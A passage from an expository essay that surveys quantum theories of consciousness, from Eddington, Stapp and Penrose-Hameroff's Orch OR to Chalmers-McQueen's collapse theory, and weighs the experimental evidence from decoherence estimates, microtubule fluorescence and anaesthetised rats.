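It also does not separate people from machines. If consciousness can determine the outcomes of single quantum events in a brain without changing how often each outcome occurs, it could do the same in a computer with a photon device, or in a lump of radioactive iodine. Compton would need another reason to think this happens only in brains.

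Aaronson avoids the dilemma by looking for freedom in Knightian uncertainty, which can't be reliably expressed as probabilities, rather than in quantum chance. He compares two bugs in a program. A programmer can calculate how often a bug will occur if it appears only when a random-number generator returns 3456, but she may have no reliable way to say how likely it is if it appears only when a user types 3456. If the quantum state of Tom's brain depends on details of the early universe that nobody could learn, his choice may be like the user's input, with no known probability for consciousness to preserve or change. Aaronson requires this uncertainty for freedom, but it would take a separate argument to show that it produces experience. Nobody can give reliable probabilities for everything a country's economy will do, and few people conclude from this that the economy is conscious.

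## Theories that place consciousness in quantum events

Several scientists and philosophers have placed consciousness, or its influence on the body, in quantum events, but they rely on different features of quantum mechanics. Some propose that quantum chance could allow a mind to act on the brain. The British mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose looks for a process that no computer could carry out, and he does not think chance would provide one. The physicist Eugene Wigner proposed that consciousness causes the collapse of the quantum state. A more recent theory uses the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state to explain why experiences are private.

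The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004) leaves out writers who use words such as "entanglement" without saying how those words apply to the mind. It also separates theories that use existing quantum mechanics from those, such as Penrose's, that would extend or change it. The success of existing quantum mechanics can't be used as evidence for a theory that changes it.

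### Chance as an opening for the mind

The English astronomer Arthur Eddington made an early suggestion of this kind in *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928). He argued that physics no longer required strict determinism, so there was no longer a need to think that decisions were settled in advance. He suggested that the mind might decide what certain atoms in the brain do, within the limits that physics leaves open. Eddington doubted that a decision could depend on one key atom, but if it depends on a great many, their chance behaviour averages out, as it does in a sample of iodine. He therefore proposed that the mind might alter the odds for large groups of atoms at once.

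Eddington later saw the difficulty, and in *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939) he argued that behaviour must be either random or correlated. If the atoms behave randomly, the will does not direct them, and if the will does direct them, they don't follow the statistics of quantum theory. The same Born-rule dilemma arose when Tom chose the mountains.

*Quantum aspects of brain activity and the role of consciousness* (Beck and Eccles, 1992) places the quantum events at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. When an impulse reaches the end of a nerve cell, the cell may release a packet of chemical transmitter into the synapse, a process called exocytosis. Most impulses at a typical synapse in the cortex release nothing. Friedrich Beck, a physicist, and John Eccles, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on nerve cells, proposed that a mental intention briefly raises the probability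 of release in selected parts of the cortex.

Their model treats the trigger for release as a case of quantum tunnelling, in which a particle gets through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over. A simple estimate of the probability is

p ≈ e^(−2κd),

where d is the width of the barrier and κ depends on its height and on the particle's mass. Suppose that p is 0.25 and that an intention raises it to 0.30. With 10,000 synapses, the expected number of releases goes up from 2,500 to 3,000, which could be enough to make a cell fire.

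Eccles was a dualist who thought the self was separate from the brain, and critics of dualism often ask how such a self could move matter without supplying energy. Eccles answered that the self only selects among outcomes that are all consistent with the conservation of energy. Even if this is right, the selection would change the probabilities of those outcomes. The standard deviation for 10,000 synapses is about 43, so 500 extra releases would be more than eleven standard deviations above the expected number, and the Born rule would give the wrong probabilities for releases in people who decide to move.

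A defender could say that the intention changes the barrier but not the Born rule. The intention would have to make the barrier about 13 per cent narrower to raise p from 0.25 to 0.30. But then something non-physical would be altering a physical structure, which it could do just as well in a deterministic brain.

In Beck and Eccles's theory, the self is already conscious, and chance is supposed to let it act rather than make it conscious. Tunnelling gives no reason to favour brains over computers, since electrons tunnel in transistors too. If computers have no experience on this view, it is because no self is attached to them, and the theory's physics does not explain why a self should be attached to a brain. However, a self that nudged a chip's electrons could affect the output only if the change survived the chip's logic gates, which correct small disturbances in the signal.

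### Holding a brain state in place

The American physicist Henry Stapp sought a way for the mind to influence the brain without changing quantum probabilities. In *The Hard Problem*, he described mind and brain as a single quantum system, and he later proposed a mechanism for attention based on repeated observation.

Suppose that Tom is trying to keep his arm raised, and that a pattern of activity in his brain, which we can call "hold", keeps it up. Left alone, the pattern would turn into another one, "release", over the next tenth of a second. In the simplest model, its quantum state rotates steadily through 90 degrees from |hold⟩ to |release⟩, passing through superpositions of the two. If something checks the pattern N times at equal intervals, the probability that every check finds "hold" is

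[cos²(90°/N)]^N.

| Checks in a tenth of a second | Probability that every check finds "hold" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 |

After a short interval the state has rotated only slightly, so a check nearly always returns it to |hold⟩, and the rotation starts again. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect, after the Greek philosopher who argued that a flying arrow cannot move, and they have observed it in atoms. Stapp suggested that an effort of attention consists of asking the same question of the brain in rapid succession, which holds a plan of action in place long enough to take effect. He drew on William James, who thought that the essential act of will is keeping attention on a difficult idea.

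Each answer obeys the Born rule, so Stapp avoids the dilemma that Eddington, Beck and Eccles faced. But his mechanism hardly relies on chance, since it works best when the checks are so frequent that the result is almost certain. The textbook theory also leaves open which measurement takes place and when, and his mechanism relies on that gap.

The philosophers David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen press this point in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021), where they explain that Stapp needs a third process, which he calls "asking a question of nature", besides the Schrödinger equation and collapse. If the state of Tom's brain determines which question he asks, his mind seems to add nothing. If nothing physical determines it, the theory explains his action by another choice that it does not explain. Stapp replies, in effect, that some things have to be basic and that asking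 questions is one of them. That is legitimate, but the equations then don't specify which systems can ask questions, so we can't use them to determine whether a computer could.

### Searle's argument from free choice

The American philosopher John Searle reasoned in the other direction, from the experience of choosing to quantum mechanics. When Tom thinks about his holiday, his reasons for going to the mountains do not seem to force him to go. Searle called this felt lack of compulsion "the gap", and in *Freedom and Neurobiology* (2007) he built a conditional argument on it:

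1. If the experience of free choice is not an illusion, earlier causes do not fix our conscious decisions.
2. The only indeterminism in nature is quantum indeterminism.
3. Therefore, if the experience of free choice is not an illusion, quantum indeterminism plays a part in conscious decisions.

Many people object that basing decisions on quantum events would make them random. Searle answered that a whole need not share the features of its parts, so decisions could inherit the openness of quantum events without inheriting their randomness. His logical point is correct, since a large wall can consist of small bricks. But the Born rule also covers large systems, so it gives probabilities for the whole brain's behaviour. Searle would have to say whether rational decisions change those probabilities.

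Compatibilists reject premise 1. Tom doesn't feel anything forcing him, but he doesn't feel his nerve cells working either. Failing to notice causes is different from experiencing their absence.

Searle took seriously the possibility that the brain is deterministic and the gap is an illusion. In that case, Tom would still experience his choice as free, but he would be mistaken. The argument therefore does not support the claim that determinism excludes consciousness.

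*Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (2025) is less cautious, arguing that we should reject classical physics and adopt quantum physics because we feel free and classical physics is deterministic. Physicists have much better reasons to reject classical physics, and rejecting it does not rule out determinism, because the de Broglie-Bohm theory is a deterministic quantum theory.

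Searle also denied that running a program could be enough for a mind, but for a different reason. He thought consciousness depends on the brain's biological "causal powers". In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 reply to Penrose, Aaronson objects that this only restates the problem, like explaining a sleeping pill's effect by its sedative virtue. He credits Penrose with trying to say what makes the brain special.

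### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system cannot prove every true statement if it contains enough arithmetic and a machine could check its proofs. In particular, it cannot prove its own consistency. Penrose used this result in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) to argue that human understanding is not a computation. One version of his argument resembles the proof about the halting problem.

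Suppose that a program A captures every method mathematicians can use to establish that a computation will run for ever. List all the programs that take a whole number as input, and let C_q(n) be the qth program running on the number n. Given q and n, A stops only if it establishes that C_q(n) runs for ever. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that whenever it stops, C_q(n) does run for ever.

Now give A the same number twice, so that it examines C_n(n). A's behaviour depends on just one number, so it must match one of the programs on the list. If that is program k, then A(n, n) = C_k(n) for every n, and in particular

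A(k, k) = C_k(k).

If A(k, k) stopped, it would have established that C_k(k) runs for ever. But A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation, so C_k(k) would have stopped too, and A's result would be wrong. Since A is sound, the computation runs for ever, so A never establishes this fact, even though we just have.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not work by following any program they could know to be sound. He added that mathematical understanding requires awareness, and that consciousness must therefore involve something no computer can do.

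The proof about A and C_k(k) is correct, but unless we know that A is sound, we don't know that C_k(k) runs forever. The standard reply is that people may lack this knowledge about themselves. Their methods might be inconsistent, or consistent but impossible for them to verify, especially if A is a program as complicated as a brain. A computer given the assumption that A is sound could also derive that C_k(k) runs forever.

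The history of logic supports this reply. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, based arithmetic on principles he thought evident, but Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. Aaronson says he is very confident that the usual axioms for arithmetic are consistent. He says the standard theory of sets seems consistent too, but he has no idea whether it remains consistent with one very strong extra axiom. Gödel's theorem does not stop a computer from guessing about consistency by the same fallible process people use. Turing had already argued similarly that the theorem limits only machines that never make mistakes, and that people do make them.

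Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that what matters is what they can see to be true in principle. He also thought it implausible that evolution had given us a sound program for mathematics that we could never recognise as sound. In a 2016 debate with Aaronson, he suggested setting Gödel's theorem aside and arguing from evolution instead. He said that a program for producing mathematical truths would not have helped our ancestors escape from sabre-toothed tigers, so natural selection must have given them a general ability to understand, which we now apply to mathematics. That seems plausible, but it doesn't support the other premise Penrose needs, that general understanding is not algorithmic.

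Penrose's argument also leaves a gap between mathematics and experience. Aaronson remarks that a device that could solve the halting problem would seem just as robotic as an ordinary computer, and he asks why a "big hardware upgrade" should make consciousness less mysterious. The woman with the kidney stone can be in pain without understanding any theorem, so Penrose would have to show that whatever lets mathematicians understand a proof is also involved in her pain.

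### A deterministic universe that no computer could predict

If Penrose is right, the mind needs more than quantum chance. A photon device can supply a computer with random bits, but these do not give it a reliable way to solve the halting problem. Penrose therefore looked for a process that is neither algorithmic nor merely random.

He showed that such a process is possible by describing a toy universe whose complete state at any moment is a pair of whole numbers, (m, n). The next state is (m + 1, n) if a certain all-purpose computer would eventually stop when given the number m, and (n + 1, m) if it would run forever.

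Suppose the computer stops when given 5 but runs forever when given 6. A universe that starts at (5, 2) goes to (6, 2) and then to (3, 6). Each state has exactly one successor, so the universe is deterministic. But an algorithm that could always calculate the next state would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

This universe is easier to measure than the bead on the wire because its state is two whole numbers. But even with perfect data and unlimited time, no computer could predict every case. Laplace's demon could do so only if it could do something no computer can.

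The example also shows that Penrose's view does not rule out consciousness in a deterministic world. A brain could have only one possible future and still do something that no computer can. On his view, a computer lacks consciousness because it only computes. Adding a random-number generator would not help, and neither would using a standard quantum computer, since an ordinary computer can calculate everything that a standard quantum computer can, though far more slowly.

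### Gravity and microtubules

Penrose needed a place for such a process in physics, and he chose collapse. In conversation with Aaronson he agreed with Everett that quantum mechanics as it stands implies many worlds, but he took this as proof that the theory is incomplete. According to general relativity, mass curves spacetime. If a heavy object is in a superposition of two places, spacetime is therefore in a superposition of two shapes. Penrose proposed that such a superposition is unstable and collapses by itself after a time of about

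τ ≈ ħ/E_G.

Here E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. This energy grows as the object gets heavier or its two positions move apart. Penrose calls this process objective reduction because it happens whether or not anyone is observing.

To calculate the energy for a collapse after 25 milliseconds, we divide ħ, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, by 0.025 seconds:

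E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴)/0.025 ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

A single photon of visible light carries roughly a hundred trillion times the self-energy of a superposition that lasts 25 milliseconds. Collapse time is inversely proportional to self-energy, so a superposition with ten times as much would last only 2.5 milliseconds. An isolated atom would take far longer than 25 milliseconds to collapse, and a large object such as a cat would collapse almost at once.

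The American anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in the microtubules of nerve cells. Microtubules, which other cells also contain, are hollow tubes about 25 millionths of a millimetre across that help give the cell its shape and transport material inside it. Their walls usually consist of 13 parallel strands of a protein called tubulin. Hameroff proposed that tubulins can exist in superpositions of different states, and that many of them can act together as a quantum computer. In the 1990s he and Penrose estimated that a collapse after 25 milliseconds would need about 20 billion tubulins in a joint superposition.

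Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, call the combined theory "Orch OR", for orchestrated objective reduction. It describes a repeating cycle:

1. While a nerve cell gathers signals from other cells, its microtubules carry out a quantum computation. Biological processes in the cell "orchestrate" the computation.
2. Direct connections between nerve cells, called gap junctions, allow microtubules in many cells to become entangled.
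3. When E_G is large enough, the superposition collapses by objective reduction, and this collapse is a moment of experience.
4. The state that results influences the cell's membrane and synapses, and so affects whether it fires.

Hameroff (2012), in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, puts the rate of conscious moments at about 40 a second, or one every 25 milliseconds, which matches a known rhythm of electrical activity in the brain. He and Penrose admitted early on, in *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, that a warm, wet and noisy brain seems poorly suited to delicate quantum effects.

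The theory is also incomplete. The formula for τ gives the time at which a superposition will collapse but not the state that will result, and Chalmers and McQueen point out that Penrose has not fully specified how the collapse unfolds. The physicist Lajos Diósi independently proposed a similar collapse with a complete set of equations, but in his version the result is a matter of chance, which Penrose does not want. Hameroff (1998) says that the results are neither fully deterministic nor random, because a "non-computable factor" built into spacetime influences them. No existing theory describes this factor. Penrose can reply that a future theory uniting gravity and quantum mechanics might describe it, and that we should expect such a theory to contain surprises. That is possible, but physicists have not yet found the factor, and it is proposed because the argument from Gödel's theorem requires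 it.

If the factor changes how often each result occurs, the theory requires revising the Born rule. Penrose can accept this because he thinks quantum mechanics needs revising anyway.

It is also unclear why a collapse should feel like anything. Hameroff answers that a primitive form of experience is already present in spacetime at the smallest scales, and that the brain organises it. On this view, experience is a basic ingredient of the world and is not explained by non-computability. Someone could therefore hold the same view of experience even if every process in the world were computable.

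Hameroff presents the theory partly as a way to escape determinism, which he describes as the worry that our actions are "algorithmic and inevitable". Penrose's toy universe shows that these are separate worries, because our actions might depend on a non-computable process, so that we aren't computers, and still have only one possible outcome.

### Consciousness as the cause of collapse

Hameroff and Penrose propose that collapse causes consciousness. Wigner proposed the reverse in his 1961 article *Remarks on the Mind-Body Question*. The physicists Fritz London and Edmond Bauer had suggested an idea similar to Wigner's in 1939.

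Wigner imagined a friend who watches for a flash of light and later tells him whether there was one. If the friend were only a measuring device, the Schrödinger equation implies that she would be in a superposition of having seen and not seen the flash until Wigner asked her. Wigner thought this absurd, because it meant that she was in "a state of suspended animation" before she answered. He concluded that conscious beings do not obey the linear equation that governs atoms. On this view, a superposition lasts while only instruments are involved and collapses when it reaches a mind.

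Critics of the theory that consciousness collapses the quantum wave function complained that "conscious" is too vague a word for a law of physics, and that the theory treats minds as non-physical. Chalmers and McQueen try to make the theory precise, without endorsing it. They answer the first complaint by using integrated information theory, which assigns a mathematical structure to every conscious state. They answer the second by noting that a conscious state could be a complex physical property, in which case the law of collapse would not mention anything non-physical. They also observe that many physicists reject the theory because it leads to dualism, while many philosophers reject dualism because physics leaves no room for non-physical causes. If collapse does leave room for them, neither reason counts against someone who accepts both the theory and dualism.

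In the simplest version, consciousness can never be in a superposition. A state that is about to become a superposition of two experiences collapses at once to one of them, with probabilities given by the Born rule. The quantum Zeno effect rules out this version. To change from one state to a clearly different one under the Schrödinger equation, a system has to pass through superpositions of the two. A system that can never enter a superposition behaves as if it were constantly observed, like Stapp's pattern with infinitely many checks, and stays in the same state forever. Nobody could wake from a nap, and consciousness could never have appeared in a universe that began without it.

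Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow superpositions of conscious states but make them unstable. They adapt an existing theory of gradual collapse, which they explain with two gamblers who start with $60 and $40. The gamblers toss a coin repeatedly, and the loser of each toss pays the winner a dollar. They continue until one has all $100, and the one who started with $60 wins 60 per cent of the time. In the same way, the squared amplitudes of two conscious states fluctuate until one reaches 1, and each state's chance of reaching 1 is the probability given by the Born rule. The more the two states differ, the faster the collapse. Superpositions of similar states can then last long enough for the mind to change, while superpositions of very different states disappear quickly.

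Chalmers and McQueen propose that the whole structure of an experience resists superposition, because the amount of consciousness cannot be what does so. Suppose that a screen in a dark room is in a superposition of green and blue, and a woman looks at it. Seeing green and seeing blue may involve the same amount of integrated information, in which case there would be no superposition of amounts to trigger a collapse. The two experiences still differ in structure, so on their proposal the woman ends up seeing one colour.

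On this view, people must sometimes be in superpositions of experiences, which Wigner found absurd. Someone in such a state would report seeing one thing or the other, not two things at once as in double vision. Chalmers and McQueen think the best option is that there is something it is like to be in a superposition, though we could never notice or describe it. They consider this a significant drawback, but reply that physicists cannot really imagine a superposition of positions either and still found the idea fruitful.

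In this theory, a system is conscious because of its structure, and chance determines only which of several experiences it ends up with. A system that never came near a superposition of experiences would never have to collapse, but it could still be conscious. Whether a computer could be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness we combine with the law of collapse. If we use integrated information theory, a device with only two parts that constantly swap their states might have a trace of experience. Experiments with quantum computers could test whether such devices resist superposition.

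The theory gives consciousness a smaller role than many people would like. Chalmers and McQueen accept that, as long as collapse follows the Born rule, consciousness has a "dice-rolling role". If some unconscious property triggered collapse instead, people would behave the same way. An ordinary computer with a pseudorandom generator could simulate the whole process. They reply that consciousness is still the actual cause in our world. A cause does not seem to have to be irreplaceable. For example, if a stone breaks a window, the stone is the cause even if a brick would have broken it too.

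### Quantum states as private experience

Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano, a physicist, and Federico Faggin, who led the design of Intel's first microprocessor, make consciousness more basic than physics. D'Ariano and Faggin (2020), in *Hard Problem and Free Will*, propose that consciousness is a system's experience of its own information. Their main argument for making this information quantum concerns privacy:

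1. Nobody can share an experience with someone else, even in principle.
2. If someone can read information without disturbing it, she can copy it and share it.
3. Anyone can, in principle, read classical information, such as the bits in a computer, without disturbing it.
4. Therefore, an experience is not classical information.

Quantum information meets the requirement because measuring an unknown quantum state generally disturbs it, and nobody can copy it perfectly. D'Ariano and Faggin add that a conscious system must be in a pure state, meaning that a complete description leaves no uncertainty about which state it is in. They compare it to a coin under someone's hand that is definitely heads, though an observer can say only that heads and tails are equally likely. Likewise, a person has one definite experience, while others can only assign probabilities to what it is.

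In D'Ariano and Faggin's theory, the state produces outcomes as it changes that no outside observer could predict, and they identify these outcomes with free will. They say that an outcome is random only for others, and that the conscious system knows the outcome precisely. This view resembles Compton's and has the same problem, because the outcomes must still follow the Born rule.

Memory, by contrast, is classical, so storing an experience means measuring it and losing most of it. If the experiencing system has d dimensions (two for one qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, and 2ⁿ for n qubits) and attention supplies M copies of the same state, the best possible average match between the original and the recalled experience is

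F = (M + 1)/(M + d),

where 1 is a perfect match. For one qubit, a single copy gives 0.67 and ten copies give 0.92. For ten qubits, ten copies give only 0.01, and a match of 0.9 would take about 9,200 copies. D'Ariano and Faggin suggest that experiments on memory could use this formula to estimate how large the conscious system is.

The argument from privacy seems to use "share" in two senses. Suppose a physicist prepares an electron whose spin points north-east. She knows its state exactly and can prepare a thousand more like it. The electron is in a pure state, so on this theory it may well have an experience, but she cannot tell from the state what that experience is like. If the experience is still private, the rule against copying unknown states does not explain why.

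D'Ariano and Faggin could reply that nobody prepared Tom's experiences in this way, so quantum mechanics does prevent others from discovering his state. But this only adds a second barrier, because Nagel's point about the bat would hold even if the bat's brain were a classical machine whose state we could read completely.

Another difficulty is the theory's requirement that a conscious system be in a pure state. Two entangled systems do not each have a pure state of their own, so on this theory they cannot be separate conscious beings, and air, light and warmth constantly entangle a brain with its surroundings. D'Ariano and Faggin answer that a conscious system must exchange only classical information with its environment, because otherwise the two would merge into a larger being. Their answer therefore requires some part of the brain to stay well isolated while it thinks.

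Campero and colleagues list non-computability and quantum properties as separate objections to conscious computers, and the theories here illustrate the difference. Penrose thinks that a computer could not do everything a conscious mind does. D'Ariano and Faggin do not explicitly say whether a computer could be conscious, but they say that one could simulate the process they describe by multiplying matrices, with a few gigabytes of memory being enough for about a dozen qubits. If a pseudorandom generator picked the outcomes, the simulation would make "free" choices with the same statistics as the original. But anyone could read and copy its bits, so by their principles it would have no experience of the kind they describe. Replacing the generator with a photon device would make the choices unpredictable, but anyone could still copy the bits just as easily.

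## Evidence on quantum effects and chance in the brain

Most quantum theories of consciousness make claims about the brain that experiments could support or undermine. The evidence bears on three questions:

- Do quantum superpositions last long enough in the brain to affect its signals?
- Does the brain amplify microscopic chance events until they change what someone does?
- Does either of these have anything to do with consciousness?

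Whether superpositions last in the brain, whether quantum events affect nerve impulses, and whether consciousness depends on quantum processes are separate questions. Light-sensitive cells in the eye respond to single photons, so a quantum event could decide whether someone in a dark room reports a flash, even if no superposition lasts in her brain. A superposition could also last a second inside a protein without changing a single nerve impulse. A quantum process could affect nerve impulses in someone who is unconscious under anaesthetic.

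### How long superpositions last

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) estimated how quickly a brain's warm surroundings would cause decoherence. He began with a nerve cell in a superposition of firing and resting. When a cell fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so in the superposition each ion is both inside and outside the cell, in positions about ten nanometres (billionths of a metre) apart. Any molecule that bounces off one of these ions carries away information about which side the ion is on. Tegmark calculated that such collisions would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas a nerve impulse takes about a thousandth of a second.

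He then turned to microtubules, where Hameroff and Penrose locate consciousness. He considered a "kink", an electrical disturbance that travels along the tube, in a superposition of two places. A nearby ion in the surrounding fluid would destroy this superposition in a time of about

τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (NKq²s).

Here a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, T is the temperature, N is the number of unit charges q in the kink, s is the distance between the kink's two positions, and k and K are constants of nature. The result was about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A kink takes several million times longer than that to travel along even a short microtubule.

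In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accepted that a neuron is unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and resting, but replied that their theory contains no kinks. They recalculated the decoherence time for tubulin, the protein in microtubule walls.

| Assumption | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | A moving kink | The shape of a tubulin |
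| Separation | At least 24 nanometres | About the width of an atomic nucleus |
| Electric charge | About 1,000 unit charges | A dipole, whose positive and negative charges partly cancel |
| Weakening of electric forces by the surrounding fluid | None | By a factor of 10 |
| Decoherence time | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |

The smaller separation accounts for most of the difference. Hagan and colleagues chose it because displaced nuclei contribute most to the gravitational energy in Penrose's formula. But nearby ions respond to how far the charges move, and the same paper describes tubulin changing shape by about a tenth of the radius of one of its halves, or roughly 0.2 nanometres. With that separation, their formula gives only a few billionths of a second. Two shapes that differed only by the width of a nucleus would avoid this problem, but it is hard to see how such a small difference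 could carry information.

Their calculation also uses the dipole of a single tubulin, but the theory requires about 20 billion tubulins in a joint superposition for a collapse after 25 milliseconds. In Tegmark's derivation, the interference that remains after time t is proportional to e^(−t²/2τ²). If each tubulin's surroundings disturb it independently, the interference for N tubulins is proportional to e^(−Nt²/2τ²), so the joint superposition lasts for τ/√N. With τ = 10⁻⁴ seconds and 20 billion tubulins, this is less than a billionth of a second.

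Hagan and colleagues suggest that ordered water and a gel of another protein, actin, might shield the microtubules and extend the time to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds. They also suggest that the cell's energy supply might sustain the quantum state, as a power source sustains a laser, and that the tube's geometry might allow error correction. These are proposals rather than measurements. Without the energy supply and error correction, even a tenth of a second for one tubulin would mean less than a millionth of a second for 20 billion.

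They also objected that Tegmark's formula predicts that superpositions last for less time as the temperature falls, whereas in laboratories cold helps preserve them. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 assessment, finds that they mishandled the temperature range. The formula describes ions moving through warm fluid, and a cell near absolute zero would be frozen, so the formula's failure there is weak evidence that it fails for a brain at 37 degrees.

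More recently, Hameroff and Penrose have considered much faster collapses. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, explain that if a collapse occurred every 10⁻⁷ seconds, coherence would need to last for far less time but involve about 10¹⁵ tubulins. Slower rhythms of experience would come from beats between fast oscillations. For example, oscillations of 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles a second produce 40 beats a second. Ma and Wang consider coherence lasting roughly 10⁻⁷ seconds reasonable, but say it is highly uncertain whether enough mass could stay in superposition long enough in a nerve cell.

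Tegmark also made a more general argument that does not depend on microtubules. If different patterns of firing go with different experiences, a quantum process that contributes to experience has to interact with nerve cells, and that interaction will destroy its superposition. Hagan and colleagues answer that the gel could isolate the microtubules while they compute, then liquefy to let the result out. That would allow a quantum computation between two experiences, but the nerve cells would receive only its result.

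Not every quantum theory needs coherence to last. In his reply to Tegmark, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), Stapp says that his theory relies on strong decoherence and that the effects it uses survive. However, fast decoherence creates a new problem for the simple model of attention as repeated checking. If the surrounding ions already distinguish "hold" from "release" far more often than a mind could, they will keep the pattern in place whether or not Tom is paying attention. Tegmark notes that Wigner, by contrast, gave up the idea that consciousness causes collapse after he read an early paper on decoherence.

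In an April 2026 preprint, the physicist Onur Pusuluk also accepts Tegmark's short decoherence times. According to Sutter, in *New Quantum Brain Theory Suggests Neurons May Hide Invisible Information*, Pusuluk argues that decoherence leaves classical correlations between parts of a neuron, and that these could affect how soon the neuron can fire again. The proposal is purely theoretical so far. If it is right, quantum events could influence signalling even after coherence is lost.

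### Light in microtubules

Experiments have found quantum effects in microtubules, though not the superpositions of mass that Penrose's theory requires. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and emits some of it as fluorescence. In *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (2023), Babcock and colleagues predicted that large networks of tryptophan would show superradiance, in which many molecules share the energy of absorbed light and emit it together faster than any would alone. Ma and Wang report that the predicted networks involve tens of thousands of tryptophans, and that assembled microtubules did fluoresce more efficiently. The effect appeared at room temperature.

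This counts against the idea that warmth prevents all collective quantum effects in proteins. But a superradiant state releases its energy faster than a single molecule does, so superradiance does not show that coherence lasts long. It is also unclear what would supply the energy to excite tryptophan in a living brain. Each excitation takes about 4.4 electronvolts, more than 160 times the typical thermal energy at body temperature. Experimenters use ultraviolet light, very little of which gets through the skull. Some chemical reactions in cells may release enough energy.

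Another experiment measured how far absorbed energy travels between tryptophans in microtubules. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the average distance as 6.6 nanometres, falling to 5.8 with the anaesthetic isoflurane and 5.6 with etomidate, a reduction of 12 to 15 per cent. Ma and Wang think the 6.6-nanometre distance is hard to explain by classical hopping alone. The experimenters attributed the reduction to changes in how the surroundings screen electric forces, which an anaesthetic could cause without any special connection to consciousness. The microtubules were in solution with no nerve cells present, so the experiment did not test for effects on nerve signals.

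Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has reported that vibrations in microtubules can alter the firing of cultured nerve cells. This finding would be more relevant to signalling, but Ma and Wang say other laboratories still have to show that the effects are stable and reproducible, and that they meet the theory's quantum conditions in an intact brain.

### Anaesthetised rats

If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises them might make an animal harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They put eight male rats in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose its righting reflex, the ability to turn over when laid on its back. They compared sessions before and after an injection of epothilone B,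 a cancer drug that reaches the brain.

After the injection, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), which is a large effect (d = 1.9). Seven of the eight rats took longer. The researchers who timed them did not know which injections contained the drug. When Khan and colleagues left out eight outlying measurements, the difference remained statistically significant, but the confidence interval fell to between 13 and 43 seconds.

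The main weakness is that every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so some of the delay may reflect growing tolerance to isoflurane. In the main group, times fell slightly before the injection, which suggests no tolerance. But those sessions were further apart than the later ones, and a comparison of sessions two days apart suggested that tolerance might add about 40 seconds. Khan and colleagues regard this as a cautious estimate and think it is too small to explain the result.

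Their other data make tolerance harder to dismiss. In four rats that never received the drug, times rose by 69 seconds between the first and last sessions, about 70 days apart. After a 41-day break, these rats' times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate Khan and colleagues found in the drugged rats. Over the two to three weeks of drug sessions, a rise at that rate would add roughly 40 to 50 seconds to the average. The estimates are imprecise, and sessions two days apart in the undrugged rats counted against tolerance. Testing a second group on the same schedule, with a dummy injection in place of the drug, would separate the drug's effect from tolerance.

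Other studies provide some support. Ma and Wang report that researchers broadly replicated the effect in mice using different drugs that act on microtubules. Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat study, says in *Conscious active inference II* that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that such drugs interact with isoflurane. Evidence from people is weaker. Breast cancer patients who had taken microtubule-stabilising drugs needed more opioid painkiller during surgery and had a stronger blood pressure response to the incision, but Khan and colleagues note that the amount of anaesthetic did not differ significantly.

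Even a firmly established effect would have classical explanations. Microtubules are the tracks along which nerve cells transport materials to their synapses, so a drug that changes them could alter signalling and therefore sensitivity to anaesthetic. Khan and colleagues accept that their result may be compatible with classical theories, but think it favours quantum ones because only the quantum theories predicted that microtubules would matter. This gives the quantum theories modest support, since researchers had suspected since the 1960s, without invoking quantum coherence, that anaesthetics act on microtubules.

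Isoflurane acts on many other targets. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) reports that mice became more resistant to the anaesthetic when a calcium channel was altered so that isoflurane no longer activated it. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a review from August 2026, describes another route, in which isoflurane reduces the energy supply at synapses and disrupts transmitter release. It does not conclude that all anaesthetics share one mechanism. None of these findings about how anaesthetics remove consciousness requires a lasting superposition.

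### Nuclear spins

The American physicist Matthew Fisher looks for coherence in the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, which are better protected because their spin, a quantum property, interacts only weakly with the surroundings. He proposes that phosphates and calcium form small clusters called Posner molecules, each containing six phosphorus nuclei, whose spins might stay coherent for seconds or longer. If two clusters became entangled and entered different nerve cells, they might release calcium at the same time and so coordinate the cells' firing.

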